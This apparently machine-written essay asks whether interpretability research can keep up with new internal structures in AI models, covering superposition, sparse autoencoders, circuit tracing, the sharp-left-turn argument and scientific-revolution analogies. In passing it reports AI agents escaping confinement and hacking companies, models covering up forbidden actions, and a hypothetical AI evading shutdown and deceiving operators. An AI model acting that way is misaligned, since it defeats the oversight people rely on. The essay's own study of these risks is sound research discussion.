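# Can Interpretability Keep Pace with the New Internal Structures of AI Systems?

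## What is inside a trained model, and what it means to understand it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most of the field's work now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models read text and produce more of it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers design the training procedure but do not write the computations that result from it, so researchers have to discover those afterwards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn".

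### Weights and activations

A neural network turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing negative sums with zero. A large model can have trillions of weights, which are random before training.

Training then adjusts the weights. The procedure feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the probabilities it assigns to the next token with the token that actually follows, and computes for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to the next stretch of text. Later stages reward good answers instead of correct predictions, but they change the weights in much the same way.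 No one decides that a certain group of weights will handle French grammar or the capitals of American states, and if such a group forms, it is because it made the error smaller.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a trained model's weights to a compiled computer program, a string of machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Ordinary compiled software began as source code that somebody wrote, whereas training turns an objective directly into weights, so there is no readable original to recover. Olah discusses this difference in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*.

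Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every user and every question. Activations are the numbers that the layers produce while the network processes an input, so they change with each input. Olah compares the weights to a program and the activations to the program's memory while it runs. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, researchers with access to a model can read and overwrite every weight and activation and watch what happens, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

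### Features and superposition

A single neuron (one position in a layer's list of activations) usually doesn't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity, usually across many neurons, that stand for something such as a concept. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that became active at mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the company's researchers increased the activity of that combination, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

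Why would a network smear its concepts across neurons like this? The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a network has neurons, as overlapping patterns. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, two features sharing one number. Let f₁ be 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, let f₂ be 1 if it mentions a dog, and store only the difference:

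h = f₁ − f₂

If h is 1, the text is in French; if h is −1, it mentions a dog; if h is 0, it does neither. The code fails only for a French text about a dog, where the two features cancel and h is again 0. If each feature is present independently with probability p, that collision happens with probability p², and the share of each feature's variation that a reader of h can recover is

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

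For features present in one text out of ten, this comes to about 0.89, and for one in a hundred, about 0.99, so sharing loses little information when features are rare. The reader needs a cut-off at zero to treat positive and negative values of h separately. A purely linear reader never recovers more than half of the variation, however rare the features are, so a simple test can miss a feature that is there.

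Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds such codes by itself. They gave a tiny network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, as in the example above. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks have far more room for this, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

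Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. A neuron can also respond to several unrelated features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together. The training error is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a neuron that fires for two.

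### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation pattern is a sum of a few features out of a very large stock, a second network might learn to separate them. That second network is a sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a layer of 512 neurons. An encoder takes the 512 activations, x, and produces a much longer list of feature strengths, fᵢ, with negative values set to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up one direction, dᵢ, per feature, each scaled by its strength (b is a constant offset):

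x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimizes both the squared difference between the rebuilt activations and the real ones and the sum of the feature strengths. The second term penalizes using many features at once, so the autoencoder learns features of which only a few are needed to rebuild the activations for any given input. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. After training, researchers or other language models read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and write a label for it.

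After training on 8 billion examples, the autoencoder split the activity of the 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The researchers chose the number 4,096, and in other runs they set it anywhere from 512 to 131,072, so it is not a count of the concepts in the layer. The list of features is not unique either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that autoencoders trained separately on the same model can disagree about individual features while agreeing on the broader region of activity that those features occupy. Later autoencoders extracted millions of features from commercial models but left much of the activity unexplained.

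### Circuits, and the capital of Texas

To explain a model's computation, researchers need to know how one feature leads to another, as well as which features exist. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. The standard small example uses two attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Suppose "Ada Quillfeather" appears in a text, and the model later reaches "Ada" again. The first head records at each token which token came before it. The second head uses those records to find what followed "Ada" last time, and raises the probability of "Quillfeather". Researchers call this pair an induction circuit, and it lets a model continue patterns that did not appear in its training data.

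*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a more complex case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

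To find out, the researchers first built a stand-in for the model by replacing its neurons with 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what layers compute as well as what they contain. For this one prompt, they then drew a graph of which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others, removed the weak links, and grouped features of similar meaning by hand. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate a group that promotes saying the name of some capital. That group and the Texas features together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so the model uses both.

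The graph describes a stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model, and the team tested it on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" group largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model continue with something that was not a capital. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing the middle step, which never appears in the text, therefore changed the answer as the hypothesis predicted.

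Anthropic researchers have since done a similar experiment with another technique, as the blog Astral Codex Ten describes. When asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, a Claude model internally activates "France". When the researchers replace "France" with "China", the model gives China's currency instead.

These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then their graphs capture a small fraction of what the model is doing.

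### Four grades of understanding

The Golden Gate feature, the Dallas graph and the induction circuit are quite different results of "understanding" a model. We can separate four grades of understanding: naming what a part responds to, tracing one answer, explaining an ability across inputs, and predicting behaviour in new situations.

Naming is the easiest to do in bulk, but also the easiest to overrate. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the label on the Golden Gate feature because it fits only the strongest activations, and most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Even an accurate label doesn't show that the model uses the information. Hu and colleagues note that networks can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. A feature may also have the opposite effect from the one its name suggests. In Claude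 Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic found features for security risks and unsafe code that were active when the model took overly aggressive actions on the computer it was running on. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that the features had restrained the model because they were part of thoughts that an action was risky and should be avoided.

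Tracing one answer, as in the Dallas example, shows what a part does in that case. Every prompt needs a new graph, and Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods explain the choice of a single token. It is much harder to trace behaviour over a long answer, let alone over a day of work by an AI agent.

To explain an ability across inputs, researchers collect many prompts that require it and look for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's performance on all of them. The classic example is completing a sentence such as "Anna and Paul came in, and Paul gave the key to" with "Anna". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists the parts of the circuit that researchers found for this task: some detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and some copy the other name to the output. It counts this circuit and the induction circuit as the field's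 strongest evidence, though both concern narrow skills. Such accounts are also hard to test because, as Hu and colleagues point out, later components partly compensate when researchers disable an attention head. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the head with this compensation.

Prediction is the most demanding grade of understanding. An account must forecast what the model will do in circumstances that weren't used to build it, which is what anyone worried about a dangerous model would want. The evidence so far is thin. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its situation were changed. Agents with tools that translate activations into words did no better than agents that had only the transcripts. This result counts against one family of tools and leaves circuits untested, but it shows that a readable report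 on a model's internals doesn't necessarily improve predictions.

Shi and colleagues have published a finer scale of six levels, from a feature merely being encoded to an account that predicts cases "it was not fitted to". They warn that the levels do not form a strict ladder, because researchers can replace part of a network with a substitute that preserves its behaviour and still be wrong about how the original computed it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". A workable minimum is mapping, which means finding an internal structure (a learned part of the network, of any size, that does an identifiable job) and explaining its function well enough to predict the effect of changing it. The Texas features pass that test on the Dallas prompt, but the security-risk features did not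 when Anthropic had only their names.

People who disagree about whether understanding can keep up with AI often have different grades of understanding in mind. Someone who thinks of naming can point to the growth from 4,096 features in a toy model in 2023 to 30 million in a commercial one in 2025, and conclude that the field is advancing quickly. Someone who thinks of prediction sees very little progress over the same years. Researchers' aims differ along similar lines. Barez and colleagues describe one camp that wants useful safety tools soon and does not require a complete account of the model, and another that wants complete causal understanding even if it takes a lot of resources. The two camps could accept every experiment described above and still give opposite answers about whether understanding is keeping up.

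### The interpretability gap

Barez and colleagues define the interpretability gap as the disparity between models' capabilities and behaviours and what people understand about the internal mechanisms responsible for them. They hold that the gap already exists, because explanation methods have lagged behind abilities, and that it risks widening as models scale, with untraceable reasoning and undetected deception. The definition gives no unit for measuring either what models do or how well people understand them, so "widening" can mean different things depending on the level of understanding considered.

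Each new generation of models can do more than the last. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier laboratory now has a team whose job is to work out what the company's own AI is doing. Does the gap between what models can do and how well we understand them grow or shrink as models improve?

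## The case that understanding will fall behind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect understanding of AI systems to fall further behind. This worries them because they think AI companies will build machines far more capable than any person, with goals that nobody intended. *The Problem* (2025), by Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky, Soares and others, says that if researchers build such machines with anything like today's understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction.

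Their case against interpretability keeping up comes down to five steps:

1. A model's abilities come from internal structures that training finds unaided.
2. Each new generation of models adds many such structures at once.
3. Researchers take far longer to explain a structure than training takes to produce it.
4. So the backlog, meaning the internal structures that matter for a model's behaviour and that nobody has mapped, grows with each generation.
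5. The newest structures matter most for safety, and researchers have had the least time to study them.

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical claims that experiments could support or refute. Step 4 is an inference from them. Step 5 combines a truism, that new things have been studied less, with another empirical claim, that the danger lies mainly in what is new.

Hardly anyone in the field disputes step 1; the serious disagreement is about pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is far more hopeful about interpretability, but he accepts that models show behaviours nobody planned and that people can't meaningfully predict them without understanding the mechanisms inside. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI reasoning. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, answered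 that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm later admitted that it was.

### How far along the field is

In an online chat with invited participants in September 2021, Yudkowsky counted Olah among the few people whose work was on a path to anything important, but predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He imagined researchers who had an interesting picture of the activity in one layer of a dangerous AI, but needed to know whether the AI was plotting to kill them. He reasoned that if AI capable of ending the world arrives in N years, safety research has to progress enough in those N years to control it, and he did not think it would at the rates he saw.

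Part of that account is out of date. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers now use interpretability to investigate why AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is close to the question Yudkowsky wanted answered. But they happen after the event, so his complaint about lateness still partly holds. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without putting its reasoning into text, so more of what investigators need to know is in the activations.

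In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has come between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the distance it must cover before it can deal with AI's major problems. If researchers doubled their understanding every year, they would cover that distance in under six years by the higher estimate and in just over twelve by the lower one. The argument that understanding will fall behind depends on how fast the field is moving, which neither estimate measures.

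Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as their example of a fully understood system. Its engineers could have explained the full meaning of every number in it and roughly how changing that number would affect the program's play. Interpretability researchers can usually say only that a number has something to do with a concept, much as a biochemist might say that a protein seems to play a part in Parkinson's disease. Yudkowsky and Soares put all interpretability work so far at less than one-thousandth of the Deep Blue standard, a figure they stand by but did not calculate.

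Deep Blue is a very strict standard. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku let researchers predict what would happen when they swapped in California, but nobody showed that those features stand for Texas and nothing else on every prompt. The features count as understood under the definition of mapping, at least on that prompt, but barely do by the Deep Blue standard. Whether people need the stricter standard depends on what they want from interpretability. Detecting that a model is lying, for example, may require much less than a full account of how it works.

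In a single sentence about the future, Yudkowsky and Soares write that each new generation of models typically brings "a large jump in complexity", and that this makes it hard to see interpretability ever catching up at the current pace. They don't measure complexity or count the new structures in each generation, so this is an informed impression of step 2 rather than evidence for it.

The two qualify their claim with "at the current pace", and they do not regard the task as impossible. They guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much money. About a decade earlier, they urged a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field if it could find a way to do so, and they would still recommend it.

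### Why explanation is slow

A successful study best illustrates step 3. In late 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, had recorded which sentences most strongly activated each position inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and had trained another AI to summarize the results in English. When its researchers asked Llama which number was bigger, they found strong activity at positions associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

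Yudkowsky writes in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he applauded at the end of a demonstration because he had never before seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. He also points out that a programmer could have fixed the same mistake in a five-line Python program without any research. The fix was clever, but it left people no closer to explaining how language models hold a conversation.

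The successes may make the work look easier than it is. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* notes that researchers studied induction heads, the components that continue a repeated pattern, because they were easy to study. If researchers pick the easy cases first, the time those cases took is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. The same post argues that explanation normally comes after someone has seen a model do something new. Its example is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later learns the general rule. Researchers looked inside the network for the cause only after they had observed this. In another case, the image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell, a rival called Imagen could do so two months later, and nobody stopped to work out what made the difference.

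Activations are also only part of what needs explaining. Most interpretability research studies what an AI is thinking, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, and leaves aside the harder question of why it thinks that, which would require explaining the weights. Someone could read every activation correctly in one conversation and still be unable to predict what the same weights would do in another.

Two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help with safety. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic over the past year. These changes are only weak evidence that full explanation is too slow, because a team might also postpone it for more urgent work, and the reasons Lindsey gives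 concern urgent safety work.

Recent work from Goodfire, an interpretability company, challenges this argument. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the idea of superposition has misled the field and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of weights. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are active only sparsely, and that short descriptions written by AI agents can capture what they do and help predict when they will fire. If these results hold up, they undermine step 3, at least for naming parts. But predicting when a neuron will fire falls well short of predicting what a model will do in a new situation, and Cammarata calls the larger thesis a working hypothesis.

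### The sharp left turn

The main reason to worry about the newest structures in particular comes from *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022). Soares predicts that at some point an AI system will begin to work well far outside the situations covered in its training, and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. He expects that its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its developers intend, will not extend to new situations in the same way. He calls this event the sharp left turn.

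His model for it is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well. Much later, humans became able to reason about genes, but they did not make spreading them their purpose in life. They kept the old desires and invented condoms. Meanwhile, their general intelligence let them reach the moon, although natural selection had never favoured ancestors who were good at building rockets. Their abilities generalized far beyond the conditions that produced them, while their desires no longer reliably led to reproduction.

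Soares expects the same asymmetry in AI because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, which pulls systems towards competence wherever they start. Accurate thinking serves any goal, however, so nothing similar pulls them towards the goals their developers prefer. Competence can even work against safety training, because a system that understands its situation can see that it will not achieve its goals, whatever they are, if somebody switches it off.

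Soares illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind. Its engineers train an AI to let certain video game characters remove it from play, to leave the Minecraft landscape intact, and to answer moral questions well. The training works, and they conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities grow rapidly, and it begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that is useful. He does not assume that the AI has rewritten its own code, since humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

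The 2022 post is about alignment in general, but it has serious consequences for interpretability. Suppose researchers had mapped every structure in OpenMind's system before the turn. Their maps would describe a system without the abilities that later made it dangerous. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares makes a related point about theories. Newtonian mechanics made accurate predictions for centuries, but an engineer who used it to send a payload at close to the speed of light would miss the target. The only signs of a problem were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. An account of how AI systems think could likewise fit every laboratory test and then fail the first time a system has a real chance to seize power.

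The argument's evidence is weak because it rests on one case, human evolution. Soares's critics say that natural selection was an unintelligent process, or that humans owe their lead to culture, which AI systems already absorb from text. Soares grants that developers who can see the problem coming have a better chance than natural selection did. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes offers what he considers a better analogy and sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities, though he ends up mostly pessimistic. He traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems and how much the systems will do on their own.

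The prediction is also hard to test in time. Soares wrote that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, since a model can learn to give them whatever its goals are. He might be reassured by a technical understanding of intelligence, or by AI systems passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not say in advance which levels. AI has improved a great deal since then, and some systems have behaved badly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien recount how AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their confines in May 2026, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. This trouble built up in stages over several months, which looks rather different from a single break, although Soares could answer that the turn is still to come.

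An AI system could become dangerous without developing new structures. If it gained a new reason to deceive people, it could do so with structures that earlier models also had, such as those for guessing what a reader believes. Researchers' earlier work on those structures would then remain useful, and they would need to explain only the part that had changed.

### How understanding could speed up capabilities

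Soares argued in 2023 that understanding AI systems better would also make them more capable, whereas the argument so far has treated understanding and capability as separate. He expects that if people knew in detail how language models produce their answers, they would find an incredible mess of coincidences and makeshift tricks. Anyone who untangled the mess to see what the system was aiming at would also see its inefficiencies and errors, and fixing those would make it faster and more accurate.

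He also guesses that the first big gains in capability will come before the first big gains in alignment, because inefficiency is easier to spot than a wrong goal. Each time people learn to align their AI a little better, someone else nearby can use the same insight to build a stronger one, so alignment would "always be in catch-up mode". The one exception he allows is an AI that already corrects its own flaws. It might have few left for people to find, so studying it could reveal bad goals without helping much to build a more capable system, but he thinks it would be too late by then.

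If Soares is right, we can't judge interpretability by its own progress alone. A discovery that advances capabilities more than understanding widens the gap, however good the science. This view also explains why Soares doesn't regard money as a solution, though he would gladly see a billion dollars go to interpretability. His main recommendation in 2023 was to stop building more capable AI altogether and look for another route to a good future. He thought a pause to give alignment researchers more time would not be enough, because their results would make dangerous AI easier to build.

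All of this is prediction, and Soares does not name an interpretability result that made models more capable. In at least one reported case, the influence ran the other way, and work on capability accidentally made a network easier to understand. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret with later improvements to the architecture, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data did not change. One image network can't settle what will happen with large language models, but it shows that the link Soares describes can also help interpretability researchers catch up.

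A commenter on the same 2023 post drew a similar lesson from the Wright brothers. They spent their early years improving gliders, found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong and collected their own data. They could work out how to steer a glider only once they had a capable one. Soares had anticipated this kind of reply. He agrees that alignment will be much easier to study once very capable AI exists, but says destroying the world will also be much easier then, whereas a bad glider could kill only its pilot.

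### When the backlog grows

Even if steps 1 to 3 are true, step 4 follows only for certain numbers. Suppose that 1,000 structures matter in today's model, that researchers have mapped none of them, and that they will map 100 between each generation and the next. Carry-over is the share of what is known about one model that remains true of the next. If M is the number of mapped structures, E the number newly mapped and r the carry-over, then

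M(next) = r × M(now) + E

With full carry-over (r = 1), whether the backlog grows or shrinks depends on how many new structures each generation adds. If each adds 200, the backlog grows by 100 per generation. If each adds 50, it shrinks by 50 per generation and is gone after twenty. The argument therefore fails if each generation adds few enough structures, even if training produces each one in minutes and researchers need months to explain it.

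If carry-over is imperfect and a tenth of what researchers know goes out of date with each generation (r = 0.9), M can never rise above E/(1 − r), which is 1,000. At that level, all their work goes into replacing what they have lost. With 50 new structures per generation, the backlog falls from 1,000 to about 830 over seven generations and then begins to rise. In this example, recurring structures delay the growth of the backlog but don't prevent it unless carry-over is complete or mapping speeds up. If researchers doubled their output every generation, starting from 100, they would map everything by the fourth generation.

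These figures are invented, and counting structures gives trivial and dangerous ones equal weight. But the figures show that the answer depends on how many structures each generation adds, how many survive into the next, and whether researchers can explain them at an increasing rate. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate any of these.

On the first two, Soares's own account of the sharp left turn partly supports the other side. He expects many kinds of training to push AI systems towards the same competence, because a simple logical structure underlies it. If so, general intelligence might rely on relatively few structures that recur in model after model, which would help interpretability researchers. His later prediction of an incredible mess points the other way, although a messy system could still have a simple core. But the convergence he describes does not extend to goals. Researchers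 could understand how every new model reasons and still have to find out what each one is trying to achieve.

People can't double their output every few months for long, so explanation would have to accelerate mainly through AI systems doing the work. Soares predicted in 2023 that AI would be able to help with capabilities long before it could help with alignment. If so, the AI systems in the example would have been raising the number of new structures per generation for some time before they raised E.

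## The comparison with sudden conceptual leaps in science

The problem may be worse than the arithmetic of the backlog suggests, because that arithmetic assumes that new structures are just more of the same kind. A complete account of how a leading physicist thought in 1900 would not have contained the idea, which Einstein published in 1915, that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Similarly, a complete map of today's AI model might leave out concepts that the next one uses.

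This version of the argument is a reconstruction, adapted from an argument about brains in Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022).

### Chimpanzees and humans

Soares was criticizing a proposal called Eliciting Latent Knowledge, in which developers would train a second system to report what the first one knows, including any thought of deceiving the developers. He asks readers to imagine scanning our ancestors' brains throughout evolution. At first, the researchers decode the visual cortex and can tell roughly what an animal is seeing. Their tools still work on primates. Then the animals invent an internal language and abstract concepts, and tools that could decode an image are not much use for decoding a thought about topology.

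Soares expects the second system to fail in the same way at the sharp left turn, just when developers need it most. To keep up, it would have to understand an alien mind, which would take great ability. Developers would then need a way to make sure it was reporting honestly.

Soares thought interpretability would solve the hardest problems only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI's design made it easy to aim at a goal the developers chose, and researchers understood the AI well enough to do the aiming. He doubted that any of these conditions would be met, but he still strongly supported putting more effort into the field.

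In the discussion that followed, readers asked what a perfect understanding of chimpanzee brains would tell us about humans. One pointed out that scientists who want to understand the human brain spend much of their time studying other animals, which would be odd if it taught them nothing. A defender of Soares's argument agreed that "useless" was too strong and based the case on lack of time instead. Even if human thinking were easier to understand than chimpanzee thinking, it would still be a new problem. Researchers would have much less time to solve it, because the technology would soon spread and someone might destroy the world by accident.

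This is a better argument than the one about topology, because it doesn't require the new concepts to be especially hard. But it depends on how quickly dangerous AI would spread, and we can't learn anything about that from brains.

It is also unclear how well the human case fits AI. Richard Ngo, then an AI governance researcher, discussed this with Yudkowsky in late 2021, in a conversation later published as a transcript. Ngo thought humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees partly because of a sharp cultural shift that AI training would not repeat. He argued that humans would have developed more gradually if they had been able to learn culture from another intelligent species. Yudkowsky answered that AI has advantages that brains lack, such as the ability to run on more and more hardware. He also thought the history of AI would probably contain thresholds, as complicated histories usually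 do, even if nobody could say where they would be.

Culture also complicates the comparison. Soares himself notes that much of what modern humans can do is in their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. A topology textbook, for example, is a far better guide to topology than a scan of a mathematician's brain. If AI agents developed new concepts and passed them on in written notes, a map of the weights would not show them, but people might be able to read the notes.

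### How sudden were the leaps?

The best-known account of leaps in science is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions that also determines which questions seem worth asking. As results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, scientists lose confidence in it, and a new one replaces it. He compared the change to suddenly seeing a drawing of a duck as a rabbit. He also thought that rival paradigms are partly incommensurable, meaning that no one can fully translate one into the terms of the other. Newton and Einstein, for example, did not mean quite the same thing by "mass".

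If AI models change in this way, researchers who describe a new model in terms that suited the old one will misdescribe it without noticing. But even Kuhn did not think discoveries happen in an instant. He pointed out that nobody can say exactly when oxygen was discovered. Joseph Priestley collected the gas but took it for a purified kind of air, and Antoine Lavoisier later worked out what it was, but only in part.

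Scholars who have studied scientists' private papers and working methods have found many small steps behind discoveries that seemed sudden. Charles Darwin recalled in his autobiography that he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population in 1838 and at last had a theory to work with. The psychologist Howard Gruber, in *Darwin on Man* (1974), compared this memory with the notebooks Darwin kept at the time. Darwin had been studying how species change for about fifteen months, had tried and abandoned other theories, and had already written down several parts of the theory of natural selection. After reading Malthus, he still needed weeks to state the theory clearly.

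Nancy Nersessian, a historian and philosopher of science, gives a similar account of James Clerk Maxwell in *Creating Scientific Concepts* (2008). In the early 1860s Maxwell pictured magnetism as a medium full of spinning cells. Neighbouring cells that turned in the same direction would rub against each other, so he put small rolling particles between them, like the idle wheels between gears. The movement of these particles represented electric current. He then made the cells elastic and calculated that waves would cross the medium at about the speed of light. The modern concept of the electromagnetic field grew out of a series of such revisions to the model.

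The sociologist Robert Merton published work in 1961 in which he and Elinor Barber examined 264 cases of two or more people independently making the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton concluded that such cases are the norm, which suggests that discoveries become possible when a field has the necessary pieces. Kuhn was more sceptical about what counts as "the same" discovery. He had studied a dozen people whom historians credit with some part of the discovery of energy conservation, and found that they had said rather different things.

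If AI models also build new concepts out of old pieces, a good map of the current model would contain many of the pieces of its later concepts. In a related point, Yudkowsky told Ngo that flashes of insight come to people who were "looking in nonrandom places", guided by intuitions that past success and failure had trained. Looking inside a system can reveal connections that its behavior hides, just as opening a watch reveals the gears that link its hands. Interpretability researchers can look inside a network and save a copy of it at every stage of training, whereas Gruber had only the thoughts that Darwin chose to write down.

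But Gruber read Darwin's notebooks already knowing that they led to natural selection. Someone who read them in August 1838 would have found the pieces of the theory among many ideas that led nowhere, with nothing to mark which ones mattered. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection when Ngo suggested that neural networks had improved fairly continuously over several decades. He replied that a graph drawn afterwards would not impress him unless somebody had used it at the time to predict the right abilities. The evidence from Gruber and Nersessian shows that people can trace the causes of conceptual leaps, but not that anyone could have predicted the leaps.

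### Predicting a leap and understanding it afterwards

People can understand a conceptual leap without having predicted it. Einstein worked on general relativity for about eight years, and physics students now learn it in a university course. If AI concepts are similar, researchers might be unable to predict which concepts the next model will form but still be able to work them out soon after training. The comparison with physics is therefore a good argument that current knowledge of AI concepts will be incomplete for future models, but a much weaker argument that understanding must always lag behind new models.

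*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes making a leap from following one. It classes Einstein's step as abduction, the invention of a cause or a new rule to explain a surprising result, and contrasts it with deduction, which works out what follows from existing rules. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, the researcher Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that it could have come up with them. This doubt may not last, given how fast AI is improving. The distinction also applies to people who study AI, since they could follow a model's reasoning from a new concept even if they couldn't invent the concept themselves.

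Even with a very good map of a model's parts, researchers might not be able to predict new concepts. Deep Blue's engineers fully understood their program and still had to run it to find out what it would play. Likewise, an interpretability researcher could understand every part of a model and how the parts combine without knowing which combination will appear when the model works on a hard problem for a week. The map would still be correct in that case. A concept that appears during training is a bigger problem, because the weights change and the map could become wrong.

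The comparison with teaching also makes interpretability look easier than it is, because a scientist who makes a discovery wants other people to understand it. Einstein wrote papers and a popular book, and teachers have since improved the explanations. Interpretability researchers often have to extract the concept from a network that nobody trained to explain it. Their job is closer to Gruber's than to a physics student's. Educated readers could learn the theory of natural selection from *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, but Gruber's study of how Darwin reached it came out more than a century later.

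Researchers need some of both kinds of understanding. To know whether a model is plotting something, they have to understand the concept it is using, find that concept in the network and see what the model does with it. Two studies of a chess program that plays better than people show how much of this researchers have managed so far.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a game-playing system that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead.

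In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They defined each concept as a function that assigns a number to any position. Some of these functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept's value from a weighted sum of the network's activations. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games to train the probes and 30,000 others to test them. They did this for every layer of the network's main body, at many points in AlphaZero's training run of a million steps.

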